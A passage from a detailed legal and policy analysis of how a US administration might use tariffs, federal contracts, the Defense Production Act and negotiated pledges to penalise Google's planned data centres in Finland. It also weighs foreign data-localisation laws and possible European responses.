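| Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 | Tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems | A court ruled against Trump's use of it in May, and the government appealed | The data center is not an import |
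| Section 301 of the same act | Tariffs and other measures against unfair foreign trade practices | New tariffs proposed in November | Finland has not treated Google unfairly |
| Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 | Tariffs of up to 50%, or import bans, on countries that discriminate against American trade | In use against Canada | Finland welcomed the investment |

Trump turned to Section 122 after the Supreme Court struck down his IEEPA tariffs. The Court of International Trade blocked collection of the new tariffs from only three importers, according to the customs alert *Sec 232 Tariffs on Semiconductors & Their Derivatives Effective Jan 15, 2026* (Walczyk, 2026). The outcome of the appeal is unclear, but the tariffs would have expired after 150 days, in the summer, unless Congress extended them.

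The proposed Section 301 tariffs on the European Union, China and other trading partners concern excess manufacturing capacity, according to IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). They would not apply to most of what goes into a data center, even if Google imported the equipment into the United States. 안 (2026) reports in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (in Korean) that the notice leaves out semiconductors and other goods that Section 232 already covers, as well as information technology equipment.

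Section 338 is the most aggressive of these laws. Newsroom America reports that Trump used it to ban imports of Canadian wine, large motorcycles and other products from 29 September, and revised the list of Canadian goods subject to tariffs from 30 October. He could try to punish Finland in the same way until it refused Google permission to build. But he would have to find that Finland discriminates against American trade, and he objects to Finland letting an American company invest €13 billion, which does not suggest discrimination. Tariffs on Finland would also raise the price of Finnish machinery and paper for American buyers, while Google could keep building without paying them.

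## Federal contracts, the Defense Production Act and negotiated pledges

Trump can pressure Google without a tax, tariff or ban. The federal government is a large customer of the American cloud companies, and the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets it decide who gets scarce goods first. Trump has also persuaded companies to make large public promises, though most would be hard to enforce.

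### What the government buys

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud computing to the federal government. Much of the spending is classified or spread across resellers, so the best guide to the total is the size of the biggest contracts.

| Buyer | Companies | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion in total, from December 2022 to mid-2028 |
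| CIA and other intelligence agencies | The same four and IBM | Possibly tens of billions of dollars over 15 years |
| National Security Agency | Amazon | Up to $10 billion |

These are ceilings or estimates, and agencies may spend much less. If the Pentagon spent the full $9 billion and Google won a quarter of it, Google would receive about $400 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of its parent company's 2025 revenue, which passed $400 billion, so Google could lose the contract and still afford to build in Kajaani.

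A boycott would also hurt the government. All four companies on the Pentagon contract have data centers abroad, and few others can run classified work on a similar scale. A boycott would have little effect on Meta, which has large data centers in Sweden, Denmark and Ireland but sells little to federal agencies.

### A rule against contractors that build abroad

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, lets the president set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. President George W. Bush used it to make contractors check their workers' immigration status, and President Barack Obama used it to make contractors provide paid sick leave.

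Trump could order agencies to add a clause to new and renewed contracts requiring the seller to certify that it is not building data centers abroad. Like a construction tax, the clause would have to cover subsidiaries and long leases. Under the False Claims Act, a company that lied could owe three times the government's losses. Agencies usually can't add such a clause to existing contracts unless the seller agrees.

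Trump would also have to show that the rule made government purchasing cheaper or better. His best precedent is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had refused large contracts to companies that broke his voluntary limits on wages and prices, even in their private business. An appeals court upheld the policy because lower prices would probably save the government money, but it required a president's order to have a "close nexus" to economy and efficiency.

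### The vaccine mandate

Courts examined that link more skeptically after September 2021, when President Joe Biden ordered contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. His administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish government work on time. Trial judges blocked the order before its deadline, and four appeals courts then considered it.

| Appeals court | Ruling | Main reason |
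|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit, August 2022 | Against Biden | Congress had not clearly authorized a public health rule of this size |
| Fifth Circuit, December 2022 | Against Biden | The same argument would let a president set a maximum body weight for contractors' staff |
| Sixth Circuit, January 2023 | Against Biden | The act concerns the government's own purchasing system, not how efficiently its contractors operate |
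| Ninth Circuit, April 2023 | For Biden | Illness among contractors' workers directly affects the government's costs |

Biden ended the mandate in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its ruling because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never decided the question. Appeals courts split again over Biden's minimum wage for contractors, so a president still has some discretion under the act.

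A rule on overseas data centers would be harder to defend than the vaccine mandate, which at least covered people who worked on federal contracts or alongside those who did. Construction workers in Vaala, Finland, do nothing for a federal agency. The government could argue that chips installed in Finland leave less computing for agencies at home, but moving Google's project to Texas could raise the price of the government's own computing, because the project would compete there for scarce electricity and construction workers.

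Trump could safely require contractors to keep the government's own data in the United States. Pentagon rules already require this in most cases, and the requirement would not affect Google's plans in Finland.

Congress could authorize the broader rule. In 2018 it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, even in work unrelated to the contract. A similar law on data centers would remove the dispute over the Procurement Act, but it would need votes that Trump probably lacks.

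### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the president two powers that could affect chips. He can require a company to fill a defense-related order before its other orders, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense.

The Defense Department routinely uses priority orders, reportedly issuing about 300,000 a year (Cecire, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). Suppose it ordered 20,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Texas when Nvidia had already promised its next 30,000 to a customer building in Norway. If the department used a priority order, Nvidia would have to fill it first, and the Norwegian site would have to wait for 20,000 of its chips.

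A priority order would affect Google less because it orders its own TPUs. Officials would need a competing order for the same chips or the factory capacity to make them, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, where the United States cannot enforce the act. Officials would also have to treat commercial AI as part of national defense. Congress has broadened that term since 1950, and it now covers natural disasters, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

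Allocation would suit Trump's purpose better. An order could direct Google to install its next million TPUs in the United States, or to put at least nine at home for every one abroad. That would go further than the GAIN AI Act, which would not have limited where American buyers used their chips.

The government used the Defense Production Act's allocation power to ration metals such as copper and aluminum during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used it since, according to the former judge James Baker, whom Rozenshtein (2026) cites in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far the power goes.

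### Keeping masks at home in 2020

The closest precedent for keeping chips at home comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA's) *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020) barred exports of five kinds of protective equipment, including N95 masks and surgical gloves, without the agency's approval. Customs officers held each shipment while FEMA decided whether to release it, return it for domestic use or buy it through a priority order. This process bypassed the usual export control system, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Restrictions on Exports of Personal Protective Equipment* describes. FEMA later changed the list of products and extended the policy through December 2020, according to the American Hospital Association's *FEMA extends and modifies scarce PPE allocation order*.

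FEMA made an exception that let American manufacturers keep exporting goods such as masks to foreign customers they had supplied since before the pandemic, if they had distributed at least 80 percent of their domestic production in the United States over the previous 12 months.

Copying the rule for AI chips would leave the same gap as a tariff, because chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Finland never pass through American customs. The government would have to give the order to Google itself and argue that the act covers what an American company does with chips overseas. Courts usually presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise.

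### The limits in the act

The president can use either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government has no other way to meet defense needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market and causing hardship.

AI chips are scarce, and the military uses them, so the first finding would be fairly easy. The second would be harder, because the Pentagon could get the chips it needs with priority orders that leave most of the market alone. Trump would have to claim that national defense requires American companies to have more computing power in general, and that they can't get it while Google builds in Muhos. A court might accept that, because the act leaves much to the president's judgment, but Google could raise the major questions doctrine here too.

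Trump could not use the DPA to collect his tax. The act gives him no power to charge for an exemption, and it bars wage and price controls unless Congress approves them first. He also couldn't use it to seize the chips, because Congress let the act's requisition power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The criminal penalty for disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is less than the price of one Nvidia B200 chip, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance. Suppliers would have a reason to obey, because the act protects them from damages if following an order makes them break another contract. A supplier that sent chips to Texas that Google had ordered for Finland could use that defense in an American court, though a Finnish court might not accept it.

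### An act that expires on 11 December

The DPA is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December 2026. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for only months at a time. A defense law extended it to 30 September, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. A stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then extended it to 11 December. The Senate passed that bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

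Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act again, because the Pentagon relies on it. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on 3 December that Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defense bill, the kind of package that has included earlier extensions of the act. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, if the act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renews it, but work under existing ones can continue.

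A longer renewal could narrow Trump's options slightly. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and let presidents use the act's priorities and allocation powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reported that the bill had no Senate companion as of August. Even if it passed, Trump could declare an emergency over AI, as he did over energy on his first day back in office.

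He has already used that energy emergency to support an unusual allocation order. In March 2026 the Energy Department told the oil company Sable to "prioritize and allocate" space in a California pipeline system, after the Justice Department concluded that such an order could override state law. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) reported that oil was flowing within days. But Sable had asked for the order, so the government did not have to force an unwilling company to act.

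The Defense Production Act might help Trump more if he used it to make data centers easier to build in the US. In April he issued determinations on grid equipment and large energy projects that could support federal purchases and loans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. More transformers could shorten Google's wait for electricity in Texas, though they would not get it a building permit.

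### The electricity pledge

In January 2026 Trump said technology companies should "pay their own way" for the power their data centers use. Microsoft published commitments within a day. On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to supply or buy new power generation for their data centers and to cover the cost of the grid upgrades those centers need. They also agreed to pay for that power and equipment even if they do not use it.

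The pledge has no fines and gives customers no right to sue. It becomes enforceable only when a company signs a utility contract or a state regulator sets the terms. Ohio's regulator set such terms in 2025 for customers of AEP Ohio. A new large data center there must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it reserves, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less.

The companies gained a presidential endorsement and an answer to complaints about electricity bills. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter laws, but voters later favored limits in nearly every ballot measure on data centers that year. The pledge covered only American sites, and Google announced its Finnish expansion six months after signing.

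### Investment promises for tariff relief

Trump has got larger promises from companies by threatening tariffs and then offering relief. The table shows three examples.

| Who promised | What they promised | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, August 2025 | $600 billion in the US over four years, up from $500 billion | Trump's word that it would escape a planned 100% tariff on chips |
| Pfizer, September 2025 | Lower drug prices and $70 billion of investment in the US | A three-year reprieve from drug tariffs |
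| Taiwan, January 2026 | At least $250 billion of investment in the US by Taiwanese companies | Duty-free chip imports in proportion to the American factories they build |

Apple's promise would be the hardest to check. Its $500 billion plan included payments to suppliers, its own payroll and television production, so nobody outside the company can easily tell how much of the spending is new. The government probably could not sue Apple for falling short. It could threaten the tariff again, but a later president might choose not to.

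The Taiwanese deal is easier to enforce because the reward depends on what companies build. During construction, a company can import 2.5 times the planned capacity of its American factory without paying Section 232 chip tariffs, and 1.5 times once the factory is finished. A company building a factory for 100,000 wafers a month could import 250,000 a month tariff-free at first and 150,000 later.

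Trump could offer Google similar terms, such as a larger exemption from chip tariffs for each megawatt it adds in the United States. Google would probably earn a large exemption with projects it had already planned. In November 2025, for example, it said it would invest $40 billion in Texas through 2027. To affect Finland, Trump would have to make the exemption depend on what Google does not build abroad, which would raise the legal problems described earlier.

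### Has Google changed its plans?

Google does not appear to have canceled, reduced or delayed its Finnish expansion since Trump criticized it in September. Mollman reported that on 20 November Trump was still vowing to stop the project, which suggests he had not won a concession by then. But Google could postpone work at Vaala by a year without announcing it, so a change would be hard to detect.

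### When pressure becomes unconstitutional

The government cannot use a contract or other benefit to punish people for exercising their constitutional rights. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler in Kansas lost his county contract after criticizing the commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, even if the government could have ended the contract for another reason or for none.

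The First Amendment also bars officials from suppressing speech they dislike by threatening a third party with legal trouble. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) accused Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator, of pressing insurers to cut ties with it after a school shooting. According to the NRA, Vullo told Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook some violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. Officials may still criticize speech and try to persuade.

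Under these cases, Google would have a weak First Amendment claim if Trump canceled a contract solely because of the Muhos site, since building a data center is not speech. The claim would be much stronger if he canceled the contract after Google criticized his policy, or if he also demanded changes to search results or YouTube videos.

The AI company Anthropic won an early ruling on this basis. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon instead labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with defense contractors. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington refused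 to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Google could still use administrative law if officials punished it through an unrelated decision. In *D.C. Federation of Civic Associations v. Volpe* (1971), a congressman had held up money for Washington's subway until the government agreed to build a bridge. An appeals court sent the bridge decision back to the transportation secretary to decide on the merits. If an agency denied Google a power line permit in Texas because of Vaala, Google could make a similar argument. It would need evidence that Vaala was the reason, but Trump often states his reasons in public.

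### Why a company might give in

Google might comply without suing even if it expected to win. A lawsuit needs an order or decision to challenge, and a hostile post or a phone call from the White House may be neither. If Trump issued a DPA order, Google would most likely obey under protest and ask a judge to suspend it within days, a course Rozenshtein described for Anthropic. Baker, the former judge he cites, wrote that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage."

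Google also depends on the government for much more than contracts. The Justice Department has sued it twice for illegal monopolies, and the company wants tariff exemptions and faster approval for power projects. In September 2025 its subsidiary YouTube paid $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account, although many lawyers thought the case was weak.

Law firms faced a similar choice in 2025, when Trump issued orders that threatened their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and all won in the trial courts. Nine others made deals and promised a combined total of about $940 million in free legal work, perhaps because clients might have left before a judge ruled.

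Google could try to satisfy Trump while continuing to build in Hamina, Finland, by announcing a large American investment made up mostly of existing plans and letting him take credit for it. Trump might accept that, since he has praised similar announcements from other companies. But he has said publicly that the Finnish project will not happen, so Google might have to postpone at least one of the new sites.

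## Promises and foreign laws that favor building abroad

For more than a year, the Trump administration has encouraged American companies to sell AI abroad and promised some of them chips for overseas data centers. A tax or ban on those data centers would contradict these policies, but the policies have little legal force against a new act of Congress or even a new presidential order. A few foreign laws are stronger obstacles because they require companies to keep certain records in a particular country or region.

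### The export program

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Consortia of companies offer packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. A foreign government can then get everything from American suppliers and has less reason to buy from China.

The department received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, four days before Trump's threat (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The companies get faster reviews of their export licenses and priority referrals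 for federal financing. The Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, started an initiative called ExportAI in May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package.

Trump could keep this program and still penalize overseas data centers, because an American company could sell chips to a Finnish operator, or cloud services to Finns from servers in Texas, without building anything in Finland. Trump's other remarks on 20 November fit a policy of exporting AI without building data centers abroad. According to Stan, he said the United States would join an AI accelerator planned by the Quad, its partnership with Australia, India and Japan, only "on a limited basis", and added, "We're keeping it in this country."

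William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said in March that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security also endorsed exporting AI to allies when it announced its new chip rule, five days before Trump's threat. The administration plans to name about a dozen AI companies "national champions" and help them expand overseas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*.

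None of this would stop a penalty in court. Trump can revoke his own order, and, like most executive orders, it gives companies no enforceable rights. A company with a signed federal loan would be better protected. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court made the government return $156 million to two oil companies after a new law kept it from honoring their leases. But a general tax on overseas data centers would not break a loan contract unless the contract promised relief from such taxes.

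The program would matter more as evidence. If Trump declared an emergency over American data centers abroad, Google could point to the program and ask why the government was helping other companies sell AI systems to the same countries.

### Chips for Qatar, three days after the threat

On 23 November the Commerce Department announced that it would allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centers run by American companies, which the announcement does not name. It values the chips at "tens of billions of dollars".

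If the total is $20 billion and all the chips cost the same, the American companies' share is about $13 billion, not much less than Google's plan for Finland. A 25 percent tax on chips installed abroad would then cost them more than $3 billion, even though the government had just agreed to release those chips. The deal is hard to reconcile with a general policy against American data centers abroad, unless Trump means to exempt countries that negotiate with him.

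The table compares this deal with three earlier ones.

| Partner | Size | American companies | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, May 2025 | A 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco in the first gigawatt | Framework between governments |
| European Union, August 2025 | At least $40 billion of American AI chips | None named | Joint statement |
| United Kingdom, September 2025 | About £31 billion of company investments, announced alongside the deal | Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave and others | Memorandum of understanding |
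| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 300,000 chips | None named | Commerce Department commitment to authorize exports |

A tax would probably not breach the Qatar deal, because the department promised to authorize exports and said nothing about taxes. A ban on American data centers abroad would defeat the larger part of the deal, but Qatar would be unlikely to succeed in enforcing the deal in an American court. It would do better to threaten to withhold the investments it promised to make in the United States.

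The British memorandum is weaker still. It sets out plans to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, but does not legally bind either government. Companies made their investment pledges separately, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. The United States suspended talks on carrying out the memorandum in December 2025, during a wider trade dispute. Japan and South Korea signed similar documents in October 2025.

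Of the four, only the European statement covers Finland. The EU said it planned to buy AI chips for its computing centers and to adopt security rules like America's. In return, the United States said it would "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once those rules were in place. A BIS refusal to allow any AI chip exports to Finland would be hard to reconcile with that promise. A tax on Google would not affect the promise, since Finnish companies could still buy chips.

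Congress could override all four deals. The Supreme Court held in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) that when a treaty and a statute conflict, the later one controls. An informal agreement that the Senate never approved has even less protection than a treaty.

Trump might prefer a condition like the one in the Emirati deal to a penalty. The Emirates promised to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those they host. Finland has no national investment fund rich enough to make the same promise, but Google could probably use its existing American projects to make it.

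### When a company needs a local site

Axios's Ina Fried noted in a comment published with Bragg's article that even companies that build in the United States often need sites elsewhere for reliability, for speed and to comply with laws on where they process data. These reasons vary greatly in strength.

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the shortest possible delay is:

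minimum delay = 2 × distance ÷ 200,000 km per second

Data takes at least 84 milliseconds to travel from Helsinki to a data center in Dallas, about 8,400 kilometers away, and back. The round trip to Hamina, roughly 150 kilometers away, takes about 1.5 milliseconds. The difference matters for a video call or a payment system that exchanges many messages in a row, but much less for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write a reply, and hardly at all for training a model.

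Foreign law is the strongest reason to build abroad, but only where it actually requires local storage. In April 2018 India's central bank ordered payment companies to store all their payment data only in India. It later said they could process a domestic payment abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back within a day. In July 2021 the bank barred Mastercard from adding new Indian customers for not complying, and it lifted the ban eleven months later. A company in Mastercard's position cannot move that data to the United States and keep its Indian business.

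Google faces no such rule for most of its work in Finland. EU law restricts sending personal data out of the bloc but does not generally require companies to keep it there. Since July 2023, the Data Privacy Framework has let certified American companies, including Google, transfer Europeans' data to the United States. Google could therefore run Search and YouTube for Finns from Texas.

That could change. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, because it considered US protections against surveillance inadequate. In 2023 regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Facebook data to the US. A lower EU court upheld the current arrangement in September 2025, and the French politician who challenged it has appealed. If he wins, Google will have a much stronger legal reason to keep data centers in Europe.

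Some European rules favor data centers in Europe over those in the United States. Germany's tax code requires businesses to keep their accounting records in Germany, with an exception for electronic records kept elsewhere in the EU. A German company can therefore store its books on Google's servers in Hamina, Finland, but it needs permission from the tax authorities to keep them in the United States. But a 2018 EU regulation forbids member states from requiring companies to keep non-personal data within national borders unless public security justifies it.

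| Reason for a local site | Example | Could the company use Texas instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Payment records in India | No, except to process payments briefly |
| Legal condition | Europeans' personal data | Yes, while the current arrangement lasts |
| Permission needed | German companies' accounting records | Only if the tax authorities agree |
| Customer's preference | A hospital that asks for European servers | Yes, but it might lose the customer |

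Customers' preferences may affect more computing than legal duties do. Microsoft and Amazon have created cloud services that keep European customers' data in Europe, partly to calm fears about American surveillance. Local servers only partly address those fears, because under the CLOUD Act of 2018 American courts can order an American company to hand over data it controls in any country. A customer worried mainly about such orders would choose a European provider, regardless of where American companies built their data centers.

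A foreign storage law would probably not excuse a company from an American penalty. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), British insurers argued that American antitrust law should not apply to conduct that was legal in Britain. The Supreme Court found no true conflict, because the insurers could obey both countries' laws. Mastercard could likewise obey both an American ban and India's storage rule by renting space from an Indian company or leaving the Indian market.

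Congress could avoid the problem by exempting servers that a foreign law requires. Servers for payment records take up little space compared with an AI campus, so the exemption would cost the government little at first. But it would give other countries a reason to require local servers. To protect Google's project, Finland could ask the EU to require companies to process Europeans' AI requests in Europe. If the EU did so, Google would qualify for the exemption.

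### What Europe could do

European governments do not appear to have responded officially to the November threat. Finland's prime minister had played down Trump's September complaint. In the French trade press, Le Monde Informatique's *Trump menace de taxer les datacenters américains construits à l'étranger* (2026) warned on 23 November that the threat could complicate cloud companies' plans in Europe.

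The EU has objected to other American technology policies. Eight days before the threat, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition to changes in that alliance. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that on 30 November the EU told Washington not to make Europe follow US restrictions on selling chips to China. The chip dispute is not about the tax, but it suggests how Brussels would react if BIS used chip controls to stop a project in Finland.

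Europe would have more legal options against a ban than against a tax. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission can add other American laws to those the statute covers, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. If the Commission added a ban on overseas data centers, Finland could penalize Google's Finnish subsidiary, which is a European company, for stopping work to comply with the ban.

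European courts and governments have resisted such orders before. In 1965 the US Treasury used TWEA, the law behind Johnson's investment limits, to order the American company Fruehauf to cancel its French subsidiary's sale of truck trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors sued, and the court appointed an administrator to run the subsidiary and complete the sale. In 1982 President Reagan barred American companies' foreign subsidiaries from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

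Google might still obey Washington. After Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project despite the blocking statute, because it could not risk losing access to American banks. Google has far more to lose in the United States than Total did. Google could also appoint managers in Finland who would follow its instructions, unlike the French directors in the Fruehauf case, who wanted to go ahead with the sale.

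A tax on Google's American parent would avoid this conflict, since the Finnish subsidiary could keep building without breaking European law. The EU also has an anti-coercion law, in force since 2023, that lets it retaliate when a foreign country uses trade or investment measures to force the EU or a member state to change a policy. The law fits this case poorly because Trump has pressed Google to change its plans and has not asked Finland to change a policy. It would fit better if he threatened Finland with tariffs to make it refuse the project.

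### Would keeping data centers at home help?

Jobs are part of Trump's case for a penalty. According to Stan, he compared the issue to chipmaking, whose move abroad he called "very destructive to our country". Deutscher reported that he also said companies could go to West Virginia if they would not build in Texas or California.

Data centers create many construction jobs but few permanent ones. When Meta announced a $10 billion site in Louisiana in 2024, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. At the same ratio of permanent jobs to spending, moving Google's €13 billion project to the United States would create about 750 permanent jobs. A small town might care more about the local tax revenue than the jobs.

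Security is a better reason to keep the most important computing at home. RAND, an American research organization, warned in a 2025 report that power shortages could push companies to build AI data centers abroad, which could weaken the American lead in computing and make AI models easier to steal. It recommended making it easier to build in the United States. Data centers abroad can also be hard to defend. In March 2026, drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran. Finland is a safer host, though a tanker was suspected of cutting several of the country's undersea cables with its anchor in December 2024.

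Finland offers data centers few subsidies, which weakens one possible reason for a penalty, offsetting foreign subsidies. Its lower electricity tax for data centers ended in June 2026, and on 1 September the government dropped a planned replacement worth about €30 million a year, according to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). Google announced its project eight days later. Dozens of data centers are under construction in Finland and about 100 more are planned, so the country evidently attracts developers without much help.

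Supporters of building abroad argue that other countries will use AI from some supplier, and that the United States gains influence if that supplier is American. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in May 2025 that the AI race with China would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Microsoft would profit from a policy of building abroad, but Kimmitt and other Trump officials have made much the same argument.

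In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in June for a more selective approach, in which the government uses the export program to pursue its foreign policy goals rather than simply approving deals companies would make anyway. By that standard, Google's project in Finland is a poor candidate for federal help because the company needed none, but that does not mean the government should punish Google for building there.

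The objection to Trump's policy is that other companies would take the business. American providers would have a lot to lose in Europe, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 percent of the cloud market in 2025 and European providers about 15 percent, according to Synergy Research Group. The EU also aims to triple its data center capacity (Euronews, *EU data centres*, 2026). If Amazon canceled its expansion in Germany, some of its customers could move to a German or French provider.

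Google's case is different because a rival that moved into its Finnish buildings could take over the land and electricity, but not Search or YouTube. ByteDance's TikTok announced a €1 billion data center in Finland in 2025, so a Chinese-owned company is already competing for space there.

If Trump meant that Chinese companies would build wherever Americans did, his penalty would make it easier for them to do so. A Chinese company without a license for advanced American chips could still install Chinese AI chips, or use ordinary processors to store and stream video. But European companies don't need that license in Finland, so they are more likely than Chinese companies to fill an AI data center that Google gives up there.
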